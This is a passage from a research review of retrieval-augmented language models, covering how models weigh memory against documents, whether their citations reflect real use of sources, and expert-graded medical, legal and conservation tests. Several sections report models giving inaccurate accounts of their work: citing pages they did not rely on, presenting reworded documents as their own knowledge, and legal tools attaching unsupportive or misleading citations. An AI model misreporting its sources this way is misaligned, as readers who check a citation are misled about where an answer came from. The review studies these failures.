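The size of the false change affects these rates. For the largest Qwen model, the share of answers from memory was 8.5% when the date moved by 2–5 years and 17.6% when it moved by 120–200 years. Models may fall back on memory more often when a passage looks implausible. This can improve the answer, but a citation to the passage then misleads the reader. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the passage's date and the date from memory, and flagged that the source seemed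 wrong.

Models usually used the document even when they could recall the fact without it. Qwen2.5-7B could supply the original date without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of those. This result applies when the model's memory and the document conflict. In ordinary use they mostly agree, and the experiment doesn't show which one the model relies on in those cases.

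Abbas and colleagues also tried a standard automatic check of whether a passage supports a claim, and it separated remembered claims from retrieved ones no better than chance. They attribute this to the model choosing citations that agree with what it answers from memory. This is plausible for ordinary use, but in their experiment the cited passage contained a different date from the answer. A good support check should have caught that contradiction, so the checker was also at fault. The best of the other methods, which compared the model's probabilities with and without the passages, did better than chance, but more than half of the claims it flagged were false alarms.

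These models are small, and the rates may be higher in leading assistants. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) estimated how much a model's memory, users' statements and documents each affected whether it answered correctly. Memory accounted for an average of 77% of the influence in the GPT-4o family and 38% in the Llama family. Neither study tested the newest models.

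Van Dort and Heuss examined what triggers a citation inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other. Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on a match between names, such as "Uganda" appearing in both the question and the document. The point where the model produced the answer mattered less than they had expected. Strengthening the components involved by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. This suggests that citing is partly separate from answering, although the researchers did not trace how the model produced the answers.

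A citation list can also omit documents that influenced an answer. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that correctly said two film directors had the same nationality and cited exactly the two expected pages. When the researchers removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time, they found that one cited page had little influence, while removing any of seven uncited pages changed the answer or its citations. A page can seem unimportant in this test because another page, or the model's memory, supplies the same fact, so a single case is weak evidence.

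### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

The way an assistant adds citations limits how faithful those citations can be. Saxena and colleagues compared two approaches on four datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B for almost all the methods.

When the model cites while writing, it receives a question and numbered sentences from the documents. It writes a sentence or clause, adds the number of the source sentence that supports it, and continues. It therefore chooses each citation before it has written the rest of the answer. At the end, it copies out the cited sentences as a list of references.

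To add citations afterwards, the model first writes a full draft without them. The system then compares the draft with the available evidence and inserts citations after the facts they support. More elaborate versions search again and verify each citation.

The table gives coverage first and citation correctness second. Coverage is the share of the dataset's reference citations that appear in the response. Correctness combines precision and recall, measured against the same reference citations, into one score. The advanced methods add written reasoning when citations are produced during writing, and repeated search and verification when they are added afterwards.

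| Dataset | Plain retrieval, while writing | Plain retrieval, afterwards | Advanced, while writing | Advanced, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 34% / 32% | 62% / 34% | 37% / 21% | 75% / 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 58% / 17% | 78% / 9% | 65% / 12% | 78% / 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 80% / 28% | 81% / 27% | 97% / 27% | 99% / 26% |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 70% / 77% | 75% / 67% | 27% / 94% | 74% / 77% |

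With plain retrieval, citing afterwards gave higher coverage on every dataset but lower correctness on three of the four. The trade-off was clearest for the advanced methods on FEVER, where citing while writing scored 17 points higher on correctness but 47 points lower on coverage. But on ALCE, citing afterwards did better on both measures, so the trade-off is less consistent than Saxena and colleagues suggest. The advanced methods also differ in ways other than when they add citations.

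Some of the scores are hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define coverage and recall in almost the same way, but the advanced method that cites while writing had 27% coverage and 88% recall on FEVER. They also conclude that retrieval improved citations on every dataset, but on ALCE, citing after writing scored 88% for correctness without retrieval and 34% with it.

Two annotators from a university library also checked a sample of the answers. They found that the citations backed every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations written along with the text. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes uses such as medicine and law.

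That recommendation concerns support, because none of their scores measures whether a model relied on a source. Wallat and colleagues regard citations added in a separate later step as unfaithful by design, since they don't reflect how the model reached its answer. The model may have used the same document while drafting, but the later step can't show that it did. When citations were added afterwards on FEVER and REASONS, the system attached them to existing sentences that the model had not written, so there was no drafting in which the model could have used a source.

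### Marking claims as remembered or retrieved

An assistant could label some claims as coming from memory instead of finding a page for every claim. Wallat and colleagues suggest listing "model memory" as a source. In *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama models to do something similar. For each part of an answer, the models either quote a document or write out information from memory, with a confidence score.

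In one of their examples, the model has to name the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. A document gives the place of signing as Maastricht, in the Netherlands, but doesn't name the capital. The model quotes the document for the place of signing and cites its own memory for Amsterdam, with a confidence of 0.8. The researchers produced such scores for training by having the model write several passages from memory and calculating the share that contained the right answer.

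The method helped when the documents lacked the answer but the model knew it. The larger Llama model answered 76% of those questions correctly after training, compared with 57% when it had only instructions and two examples. Its confidence also matched its accuracy slightly better. Passages the model wrote from memory supported the sentences that cited them about 90% of the time, compared with 62% for quotations from documents. But because the model wrote these passages itself, it could easily make them agree with the answer.

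The labels were also sometimes wrong. When a document contained the answer and the model didn't know it, some passages labelled as memory still contained the answer. Shen and colleagues call this plagiarism, because the model had apparently reworded the document and presented it as its own knowledge. After training, the rate was 5% for the smaller model and 11% for the larger one. The researchers did not penalise it, because they thought a good rewording could be more helpful to users.

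More detailed labels don't solve this problem. *GenProve* (2026) trains models to label each sentence they generate with a source document, a sentence in that document and the type of relation between the two sentences. It scores the labels by whether they match a reference set, so a model could get a perfect score for citing a source it had not used.

Researchers can also ask a model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Context or Knowledge* with four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. When given a document that named Paris as the capital of France, the models answered "Paris" and reported the document as their source. They gave the same answer when the document was irrelevant, but reported their own knowledge as the source.

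The researchers then tested whether the models produced these reports by rereading the document. A model keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed in a key-value cache. When the researchers removed or replaced the document's part of the cache after the answer, the report never changed. When they copied in the part for the question and answer from another run, the report changed every time, even though the question and answer were worded identically in both runs. The report therefore depends on something the model stored while answering.

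That stored information may record which source the model used, or only that a relevant document was available. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the difference matters most when the document and the model's memory agree. Afendulev and colleagues excluded runs with an unexpected answer or report, so their results don't show how reliable such reports are in general.

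### Whether faithfulness matters if the page supports the claim

There is a good case that readers needn't care how a model found its answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that contributed to it. A source can support a statement regardless of which model wrote it. A doctor who remembers a drug interaction and then looks up a reference is not misleading anyone, and the patient can check the reference. For a specific claim, such as how many dead bats surveyors found at one wind farm, a reader only needs to find the number in the survey.

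The argument is weaker for claims that summarise a body of evidence. Finding a page that agrees with the system's draft is weak evidence that the draft is right, and searching for such a page can miss contrary evidence, as the reviewers of Bond and colleagues' paper objected.

Such a search may add little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 70 of a model's 100 remembered claims are right, and the system finds a supporting page for 95% of the right claims and 60% of the wrong ones. It then cites pages for about 67 right claims and 18 wrong ones, so 79% of the cited claims are right, up from 70%. Suppose instead that it searches with an open question and keeps a claim only if most of the pages agree. If 95% of the right claims but only 10% of the wrong ones pass, 96% of the cited claims are right.

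Faithful citations don't guarantee a better answer. A model can rely entirely on one survey that found many dead bats, cite it faithfully and never retrieve the surveys that found few. But an assistant that drafts from memory can still search with an open question and rewrite whatever the evidence contradicts. Contrary evidence can affect the answer only if the search can find it and the assistant can revise what it wrote. A planner can't tell from a link to a supporting survey whether either condition was met.

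## Expert-graded tests in medicine and law

Marking a short answer right or wrong can't show whether a full answer would satisfy a doctor or a lawyer. Researchers in both fields have therefore asked experts to write the marking schemes, grade the answers, or both. In the medical tests, answers written with ordinary retrieval were usually no better than those written without it, and sometimes slightly worse. In the legal tests, retrieval reduced false statements and false citations, though many remained. Part of this difference comes from how the two fields define an error.

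### Questions from a cancer helpline

*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) collected 282 questions that patients and relatives had asked the helpline of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, a patient organisation. For each question, two oncology fellows, doctors training as cancer specialists, separately listed what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. Language models tidied and merged the two lists, and a third fellow settled the final version.

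The result is 3,130 criteria, about 11 per question, each worth up to 10 points. One question asks about studies of high-dose vitamin C alongside chemotherapy. An answer earns 10 points for stating that the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines don't recommend it, 10 for advising the patient to consult their oncologist, and 5 for giving an identifiable citation for every study it mentions. Some criteria subtract points for misleading content. The score is the total as a percentage of the maximum.

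The expert fellows wrote the grading criteria, and GPT-5 used them to mark the answers. On a sample of 40 answers, GPT-5's agreement with the fellows was only moderate (0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), about the same as the fellows' agreement with each other (0.52). When GPT-5 also wrote the criteria, scores rose by an average of 17.9 points, although the models kept roughly the same ranking.

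The 22 models scored between 46.5% and 82.3%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, but it made factual errors more often than the company's other models. Zhao and colleagues measured errors separately. They split each answer into single claims and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check them with web search, counting a claim as false only if both models rejected it. By this measure, 6.0% of answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained an error, compared with 53.8% from Llama 3.1 8B. In one answer, Llama defined stage III pancreatic cancer as disease that has spread to distant organs, which is stage IV. A patient who believed this might give up on treatment that could still cure them. Gemini's error rate may be low partly because it was one of the two judges, and a model may be less likely to reject its own claims.

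Zhao and colleagues tested web search on the 40 questions whose criteria asked for references. Search should help most on these, because some of the points depend on finding a study. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 66.8% without search and 63.9% with it, while GPT-5 fell from 73.8% to 72.8%. Neither change was statistically significant, but a test with 40 questions could easily miss a real change of a few points in either direction.

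The models searched in more than 80% of cases. GPT-5 met 83.0% of the criteria that required a reference, Gemini met 56.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 52.5%. Gemini and Claude mostly lost these points by giving generic redirect links where the criteria required a specific paper or its identifier. Some of these answers may therefore have failed because of the link's format rather than the page it led to.

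Zhao and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement largely to omissions. When answering one question about clinical trials, a model described the trial phases with search off but omitted them with search on. They suggest that retrieved material can displace information a model learned in training. This is plausible, but they give only one example and don't report how often it happened.

An LLM judge also rated 95.8% of Claude's links as supportive. This is weak evidence that the pages support Claude's claims, because the judge didn't compare the two. It rated only whether each page looked helpful for the question, based on the page's title, address and quoted text.

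### Retrieval checked step by step

In a larger experiment, reported in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts made 80,502 judgements about answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the 200 questions came from patients on an online consultation service, and half were cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question twice, once without retrieval and once with the 16 passages that a medical search tool ranked highest in a collection of research articles, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia.

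The experts judged whether each statement in an answer was true. They also compared the answer with a list of essential points, which came from a doctor's reply or the exam's explanation. The table shows how retrieval changed the results, in percentage points.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
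| Answers with every essential point | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Essential points covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

All eight changes are negative, but most are small. The largest, a drop from 68% to 62% of GPT-4o's answers, amounts to 12 answers. Two experts who saw the same statement also agreed only moderately on whether it was true. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that ordinary retrieval didn't help than that it did harm.

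Many of the problems began with the search. Only 22% of the passages supported any essential point, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the search returned text about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character. Without retrieved text, GPT-4o correctly called a patient's hormone level of 28 normal. After reading a passage that gave an upper limit of 25 in a different context, it called the same level abnormal. Text that didn't fit the question had the same effect in Wang and colleagues' minimum-wage experiment.

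The models also often cited irrelevant passages. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer and 1.8 relevant ones. Yet 95.2% of its statements that cited an irrelevant passage were true, compared with 97.1% of those that cited a relevant one. For Llama, the figures were 85.5% and 93.8%. GPT-4o may often have written a correct statement from memory and attached whatever passage was available, which would make the citation unfaithful. But Kim and colleagues called a passage relevant only if it supported an essential point, so some of the "irrelevant" passages may have supported the minor statements that cited them.

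Retrieval worked better when it returned the right text and the model used it. For essential points that a passage supported and the model cited, GPT-4o's coverage rose from 68.2% to 71.7% and Llama's from 50.5% to 56.9%. These gains somewhat overstate the benefit, because a model that cites a passage for a point has usually also made the point. For points that no passage supported, GPT-4o's coverage fell from 64.2% to 62.1% and Llama's from 51.3% to 44.8%. The models had covered some of these points from memory but left them out when given other text, as the crowding-out explanation predicts.

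Kim and colleagues then tried to repair both steps. The model first wrote an answer from memory, and the system used that answer as its search query. They trained a second model on the experts' judgements to remove passages that looked irrelevant. They tested these changes on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives Llama's accuracy, with the search again set to 16 passages.

| Questions | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Repaired retrieval |
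|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 76.4% | 78.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 58.3% | 62.8% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 16.2% | 20.6% |

This is the clearest benefit of retrieval in the medical studies. GPT-4o gained less, at most 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It gained nothing on the other three sets, where it already answered 86–93% of questions correctly without retrieval. The gains were on exam questions with one right option, so they don't show that patients would get better advice.

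Searching with a draft answer risks finding only pages that support the draft. Accuracy rose anyway, perhaps because a draft contains medical terms that the question lacks. On MedQA, the share of passages the filter marked as relevant rose from 13% to 32%. The risk of one-sided results is probably greater for questions where published studies conflict.

### Medical references that lead to the wrong paper

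*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) directly tested whether cited medical pages support the claims attached to them, which neither earlier experiment did. It introduced SourceCheckup, an automatic check for this, and compared the tool's judgements with those of a panel of medical experts. Models did significantly worse on questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where the public asks for medical advice, than on questions drawn from the Mayo Clinic or UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. A test built from medical reference material may therefore overstate how well citations support the answers ordinary users get.

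A more basic fault is a reference that leads to the wrong paper. Shin, Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search on, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, a database of medical papers. According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references had a problem, as did 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. In 77% of the errors, the PubMed number was valid but belonged to a different article, while only 0.6% were complete inventions.

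Yesil Science describes the problem as real papers cited for claims they don't contain. A wrong number is a slightly different fault, because the assistant may have named a paper that supports its claim but given another paper's number. In both cases, a reader who follows the number finds the wrong article. The error rates therefore show how often a reference fails to lead to the right article, but they don't measure how often the intended paper supports the claim.

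Errors of this kind are easy to catch because the database holds the right answer. In a sample of 270 references that experts had judged, a language model found 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about three of the other 208. Checking whether a paper supports a claim is harder because no database lists what each paper shows.

### Commercial research tools for lawyers

In late 2023, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal databases, began selling assistants that answer questions with citations to cases and statutes. They advertised retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They asked each tool 202 questions, which they had registered in advance so that they couldn't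 select the ones the tools got wrong.

They count an answer as a hallucination if it is either incorrect or "misgrounded". An incorrect answer contains some false information. A misgrounded answer is correct, but a source it cites for a key point doesn't support that point or doesn't apply. For example, an answer that correctly stated that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would be a hallucination if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. They count a refusal, or a correct answer with no citation for its key points, as incomplete.

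| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, answering without retrieval, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, but some of the tools' advantage came from answering less. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers contained hallucinations, compared with 44% for Westlaw's tool and 46% for Practical Law. Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters tools answered, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

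The comparison with GPT-4 also doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discouraged it from abstaining. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two comes closest to testing one model with and without retrieval. Of the legal tools, Westlaw's hallucinated most, but it also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for errors. An earlier study found that general models hallucinated on 58–82% of legal questions, but it used different questions, so comparing that range with the legal tools' 17–33% would exaggerate the benefit of retrieval.

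Many of the errors were misreadings of real documents. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as in force and cited the judgment that struck it down. Westlaw's tool stated that a Nebraska court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which it has no power to do on federal law. In other answers, the tool attributed a party's arguments or actions to the court. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", which is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. To notice these errors, a reader has to open the judgment, understand it and know which court outranks which.

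Retrieval can also appear to support a question's false premise. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case by a different judge, probably because the search matched the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. A closed-book model might have invented an opinion, which a reader could expose by looking it up, but a reader who looked up this case would find that it was real and might stop checking.

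Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and withholds any that the database marks as bad law. If so, this safeguard leaves the invalid rule in the answer and removes the link that would have shown readers the case was overruled.

### Errors by answer and by claim

These tools have changed since 2024. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) gives more recent figures for systems that researchers built themselves. The eight systems paired each of two retrievers, BM25 and the dense retriever E5, with each of four models. The 317 questions covered the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) in English and Luxembourg's civil code in French.

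Das and colleagues used existing labels for each claim in an answer. A claim counts as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or doesn't support it, so some claims labeled hallucinated may be true. The table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim, followed by the share of all claims that were hallucinated.

| System | GDPR: answers | GDPR: claims | Civil code: answers | Civil code: claims |
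|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 1.5% | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 5.6% | 22.0% | 4.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 2.9% | 15.5% | 4.1% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 20.1% | 3.4% | 41.1% | 16.4% |
| E5 + Mixtral | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% | 4.7% |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 4.6% | 45.8% | 17.9% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 9.5% | 32.1% | 11.2% |

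The two rates can give very different impressions of the same system. On the GDPR, GPT-5 with BM25 made about 18 claims per answer, and only 1.5% of them lacked support. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in 18 claims would be 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or about 24%, which is close to the 20.1% of answers that actually had one or more. Across all systems, most faulty answers contained just one hallucinated claim. A lawyer who checks every claim would correct most of these answers quickly, but one who checks a few at random would usually miss the error.

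Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. On the civil code, this rate is higher than the ordinary one for half of the systems (for GPT-5 with BM25, 16.6% of answers compared with 8.3%). That is impossible if both rates are based on the same claims, so the stricter figures are hard to interpret.

The researchers then repeated the test on six of the systems, using 142 questions written by an outside legal expert. GPT-4 with E5 now did best, with hallucinations in 4.2% of answers on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code. GPT-5 with BM25, the most reliable system on the original questions, hallucinated in 22.5% and 33.8%. The researchers conclude that the main trends held, and Llama did remain weak, but the first test would have been a poor guide to choosing the best system for the second.

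All six systems hallucinated more often on the expert's GDPR questions when the question had a false premise than when it asked for general legal research, and four of the six did so on the civil code questions. One false-premise question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which the GDPR does not require. Magesh and colleagues, by contrast, found the highest accuracy on false-premise questions. They accepted a refusal as correct on these questions if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources, which may explain part of the difference.

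Das and colleagues also sorted the original questions by who was likely to ask them and concluded that non-experts' questions are especially difficult. Their figures support this only for some systems on the civil code. With BM25 and Llama, 26% of answers to experts' questions contained a hallucination, compared with 80% of answers to citizens' questions. With BM25 and GPT-5, the rates were 12% for experts' questions and 3% for citizens'. On the GDPR, seven of the eight systems had their lowest hallucination rate on citizens' questions.

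Those questions, such as at what age a child can consent to data processing, were shorter and clearer than real ones. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that legal benchmarks use questions experts have already organized, so the results are a best case for people without a lawyer, who may omit an important fact or bury it in a long story.

### Cases recalled from memory and statutes supplied by hand

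Das and colleagues did not test models without retrieval, so their rates show what errors remain with retrieval, but not how many it prevents. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested 21 models answering from memory. They turned each of 1,000 American judgments into a lawyer's question and asked the models which cases to cite. They scored the answers out of 100, combining precision and recall against the cases the court had cited.

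The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8. On this and two similar tasks, 20 of the 21 models named specific cases instead of abstaining in more than 94% of their answers that scored 40 or less.

These figures are strong evidence that models can't reproduce a court's citations from memory, but weaker evidence about how many of their suggestions were false. A real and relevant case counted as a miss if the court hadn't cited it, so the figures don't show that the models invented 94% of their citations. A court's list is only one of many that a good lawyer might write. The prompt also told the models to list cases directly, which discouraged them from declining to answer.

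Telling models not to guess made some of them abstain more often. The share of low-scoring answers that named specific cases fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 89.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98.3% for Mistral 7B. Correct citations stayed near zero for all three, so the instruction reduced how often the models answered without improving their knowledge, as in the experiments that rewarded abstention.

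Chen and colleagues also conclude that models are better at checking citations than producing them. On the task of finding errors in a citation, however, 20 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 59. A model that called every citation wrong and offered no correction would score 40. The exception was SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal text, which scored 75.6.

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave three models 21 essay questions from the exam. One version of the prompt included sample questions and answers, and another added the relevant statutes. Seven law faculty members marked the essays out of 100, each in their own subject. A law graduate then checked every law and precedent the models mentioned.

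| Model | False mentions, samples only | False mentions, statutes added | Average mark, samples only | Average mark, statutes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 177 of 574 (30.8%) | 126 of 552 (22.8%) | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 16 of 139 (11.5%) | 17 of 166 (10.2%) | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 53 of 301 (17.6%) | 18 of 356 (5.1%) | 30.4 | 37.1 |

Including the statutes in the prompt lowered the share of false mentions for every model, but in different ways. Claude made far fewer false mentions and earned better marks. GPT-4o made one more false mention than before, and its rate fell only because it mentioned more real laws, which it could copy from the prompt. o3's false mentions fell by more than a quarter, but its marks hardly changed. An essay can cite the right article and still apply it badly to the facts, and the markers complained of this about as often with the statutes as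 without them.

Across all conditions, 66.9% of the precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of the laws. This fits the theory that models are least reliable on facts that are rare in their training data, since many texts quote a country's civil code but few discuss any one of its many judgments. Choi and colleagues supplied no precedents, so the experiment doesn't show how much retrieval would reduce false precedents.

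### Why the measured benefit differs

The studies disagree partly because they counted different things, and experts graded the answers in only some of them.

| Study | What counted as a failure | Who graded the answers | Most recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A missing point; separately, a false claim | GPT-5, using doctors' criteria; GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
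| Kim and colleagues | A false statement; separately, a missing point | Doctors in training | GPT-4o |
| Magesh and colleagues | A false statement or an unsupportive source | Researchers with legal expertise | GPT-4 Turbo and tools of 2024 |
| Das and colleagues | A claim that the evidence doesn't back | Automatic labels | GPT-5 |
| Chen and colleagues | A case that the court didn't cite | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
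| Choi and colleagues | A false law or precedent; separately, a weak essay | A law graduate; law faculty | o3 |

In law, a citation is part of the answer. A model without retrieval has to recall the name, volume and page of a case, which it can rarely do, so any definition of error that includes bad citations favours retrieval. Kim and colleagues' medical graders gave full credit to correct statements from memory, and GPT-4o can recall a great deal of medicine, so retrieval had little to add. The same pattern appears within medicine, where the weaker model gained most from the repaired system.

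The medical and legal tests also treat omissions differently. Both medical tests deducted marks for every important point an answer left out, while Magesh and colleagues' legal test accepted an answer as correct even if it addressed only part of the question. If retrieved text causes a model to leave out things it knows, its medical scores fall, but its legal scores may not change.

The two studies used supplied text of very different quality. A legally trained researcher who had consulted other people's answers to the exam supplied the statutes for Choi and colleagues' study, while about four in five of the passages in Kim and colleagues' study supported nothing essential. The Japanese result therefore shows roughly what perfect retrieval of statutes could achieve, while the medical result shows what an ordinary search achieved.

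The benefit of retrieval also depends on how recent the tested information is. About a third of Magesh and colleagues' questions concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, which a model is unlikely to know from training. Kim and colleagues used questions that already had reference answers, many of them about established medicine. They mention a separate study in which six leading models did poorly on newly approved drugs. A medical test of such questions would probably show a larger benefit from retrieval.

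The age of the models limits the comparison in both fields. The only experiments here that graded the same model's answers with and without supplied text used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, o3, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have surpassed all of them. Retrieval helps less with established facts when a model has already learned more of them. The cardiology reviews, which came from 2026 models, suggest that references still need checking even with better models.

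## Tests on conservation evidence and scientific literature

When an assistant with search gives a poor answer, either the search missed the right text or the model misused it. An exam on wildlife conservation, described by Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025) in *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, separates these two failures. It is based on Conservation Evidence, a database that summarises studies of whether conservation actions work. Grimwood and Christie, in *AI evidence pipelines could offer reliable support for conservation decisions*, illustrate the need for such a database with bat gantries, large structures built over roads to help bats avoid traffic. Britain has spent at least £1 million on them, and the evidence indicates that they largely fail. If an assistant included gantries in a list of remedies, a planner would have no reason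 to doubt them.

### The conservation exam

The database has a page for each action, and Iyer and colleagues used the 2,250 actions that at least one study had tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three or four questions about each action, each question with four possible answers, and automatic filters cut the total to 1,867. Two members of the database team then chose 45 questions that were clear and had one right answer. Six of their colleagues answered them with the database open and linked to the page they had used.

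Ten models from 2024 answered the exam questions with no documents, then with the right page, and then with the right page plus a random one from the same topic area. Finally, they answered with two pages found by keyword search, dense retrieval or a hybrid of both. The table gives accuracy on the 1,867 questions for five of the models, including the best (GPT-4o) and the worst (Llama 3.1 8B).

| Model | Closed book | Right page | Right page and a distracting one | Keyword search | Dense search | Hybrid search |
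|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 95.3% | 94.4% | 83.2% | 86.1% | 90.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.7% | 94.3% | 92.7% | 82.5% | 85.3% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.5% | 94.9% | 92.8% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 87.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.4% | 93.4% | 91.4% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 90.4% | 86.1% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 80.1% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the models could answer a fair number of the conservation questions without any documents. Some of those answers may come from the database itself, which is free to read online. With the right page, every model scored above 90%, and the distracting page lowered their scores by only one to four points.

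On the 45 selected questions, the models with hybrid search scored between 86.7% and 97.8%, and the experts averaged 94.8%. Only Llama 3.1 8B did significantly worse than the experts. Each question counts for more than two percentage points, so the test could easily miss a modest difference between a model and an expert. The experts were much slower, taking a median of 140 seconds per question.

Hybrid search raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 20 percentage points when the same 1,867 questions were answered with and without retrieval. Grimwood and Christie's summary gives the closed-book range of 62.6–69.8% soon after the high scores with hybrid search, but the two results come from different sets of questions. Comparing them would put GPT-4o's gain at 28 points, which exaggerates the benefit of retrieval.

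### Why the search method mattered

The next table shows how often each method found the page from which Claude had written the question.

| Who or what searched | 45 selected questions | All 1,867 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 71.1% | 61.8% |
| Dense search | 80.0% | 75.2% |
| Hybrid search | 88.9% | 83.2% |
| Human experts | 87.8% | – |

Dense search can match a question to a page that shares none of its words, but it can also return the wrong page when several cover similar actions for the same animals, because their meanings are similar. When it missed the right page, it found another from the same topic area about 43% of the time, while keyword search almost never did.

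The hybrid method took the top five pages from each search and passed them to a reranker, a small model that reads each page together with the question and keeps the best two. Reading them together lets the reranker look for the details that distinguish one action from another. Dense search may lose those details because it turns each page into a vector before anyone asks a question.

When the search failed to find the right page, GPT-4o appears to have done no better than with no search, and perhaps slightly worse. Hybrid search found the right page for 83.2% of the questions. If GPT-4o answered 94.4% of those correctly, as it did when given the right page and a distracting one, it must have answered about 69% of the others correctly to reach 90.2% overall. That is almost exactly its closed-book score. The same calculation gives 61% for dense search and 65% for keyword search. These are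 rough estimates, because the questions on which a search fails may also be harder to answer.

The experts chose the right answer more often (94.8%) than the right page (87.8%). Iyer and colleagues attribute this to overlap between pages, as the answer sometimes appeared on more than one. The retrieval scores therefore count some useful pages as misses.

### From multiple choice to open questions

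A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, so the model only has to recognise it. When a planner asks how to protect bats at a wind farm, the assistant has to identify the possible actions itself, find the evidence on each and report how well each one works. A model could therefore pass a multiple-choice exam and still leave out half of the possible actions when answering the planner.

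The exam also avoids most of the difficulties of an open question. Claude wrote each question from a single page, so an answer always existed and the tested models never had to combine studies, weigh conflicting results or abstain. Iyer and colleagues describe their scores as a plausible upper bound and expect models to do worse when answering in free text. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025), a study of the international list of threatened species, similarly concludes that models may be useful for looking up data but are unsuitable for conservation assessments unless an expert checks their output.

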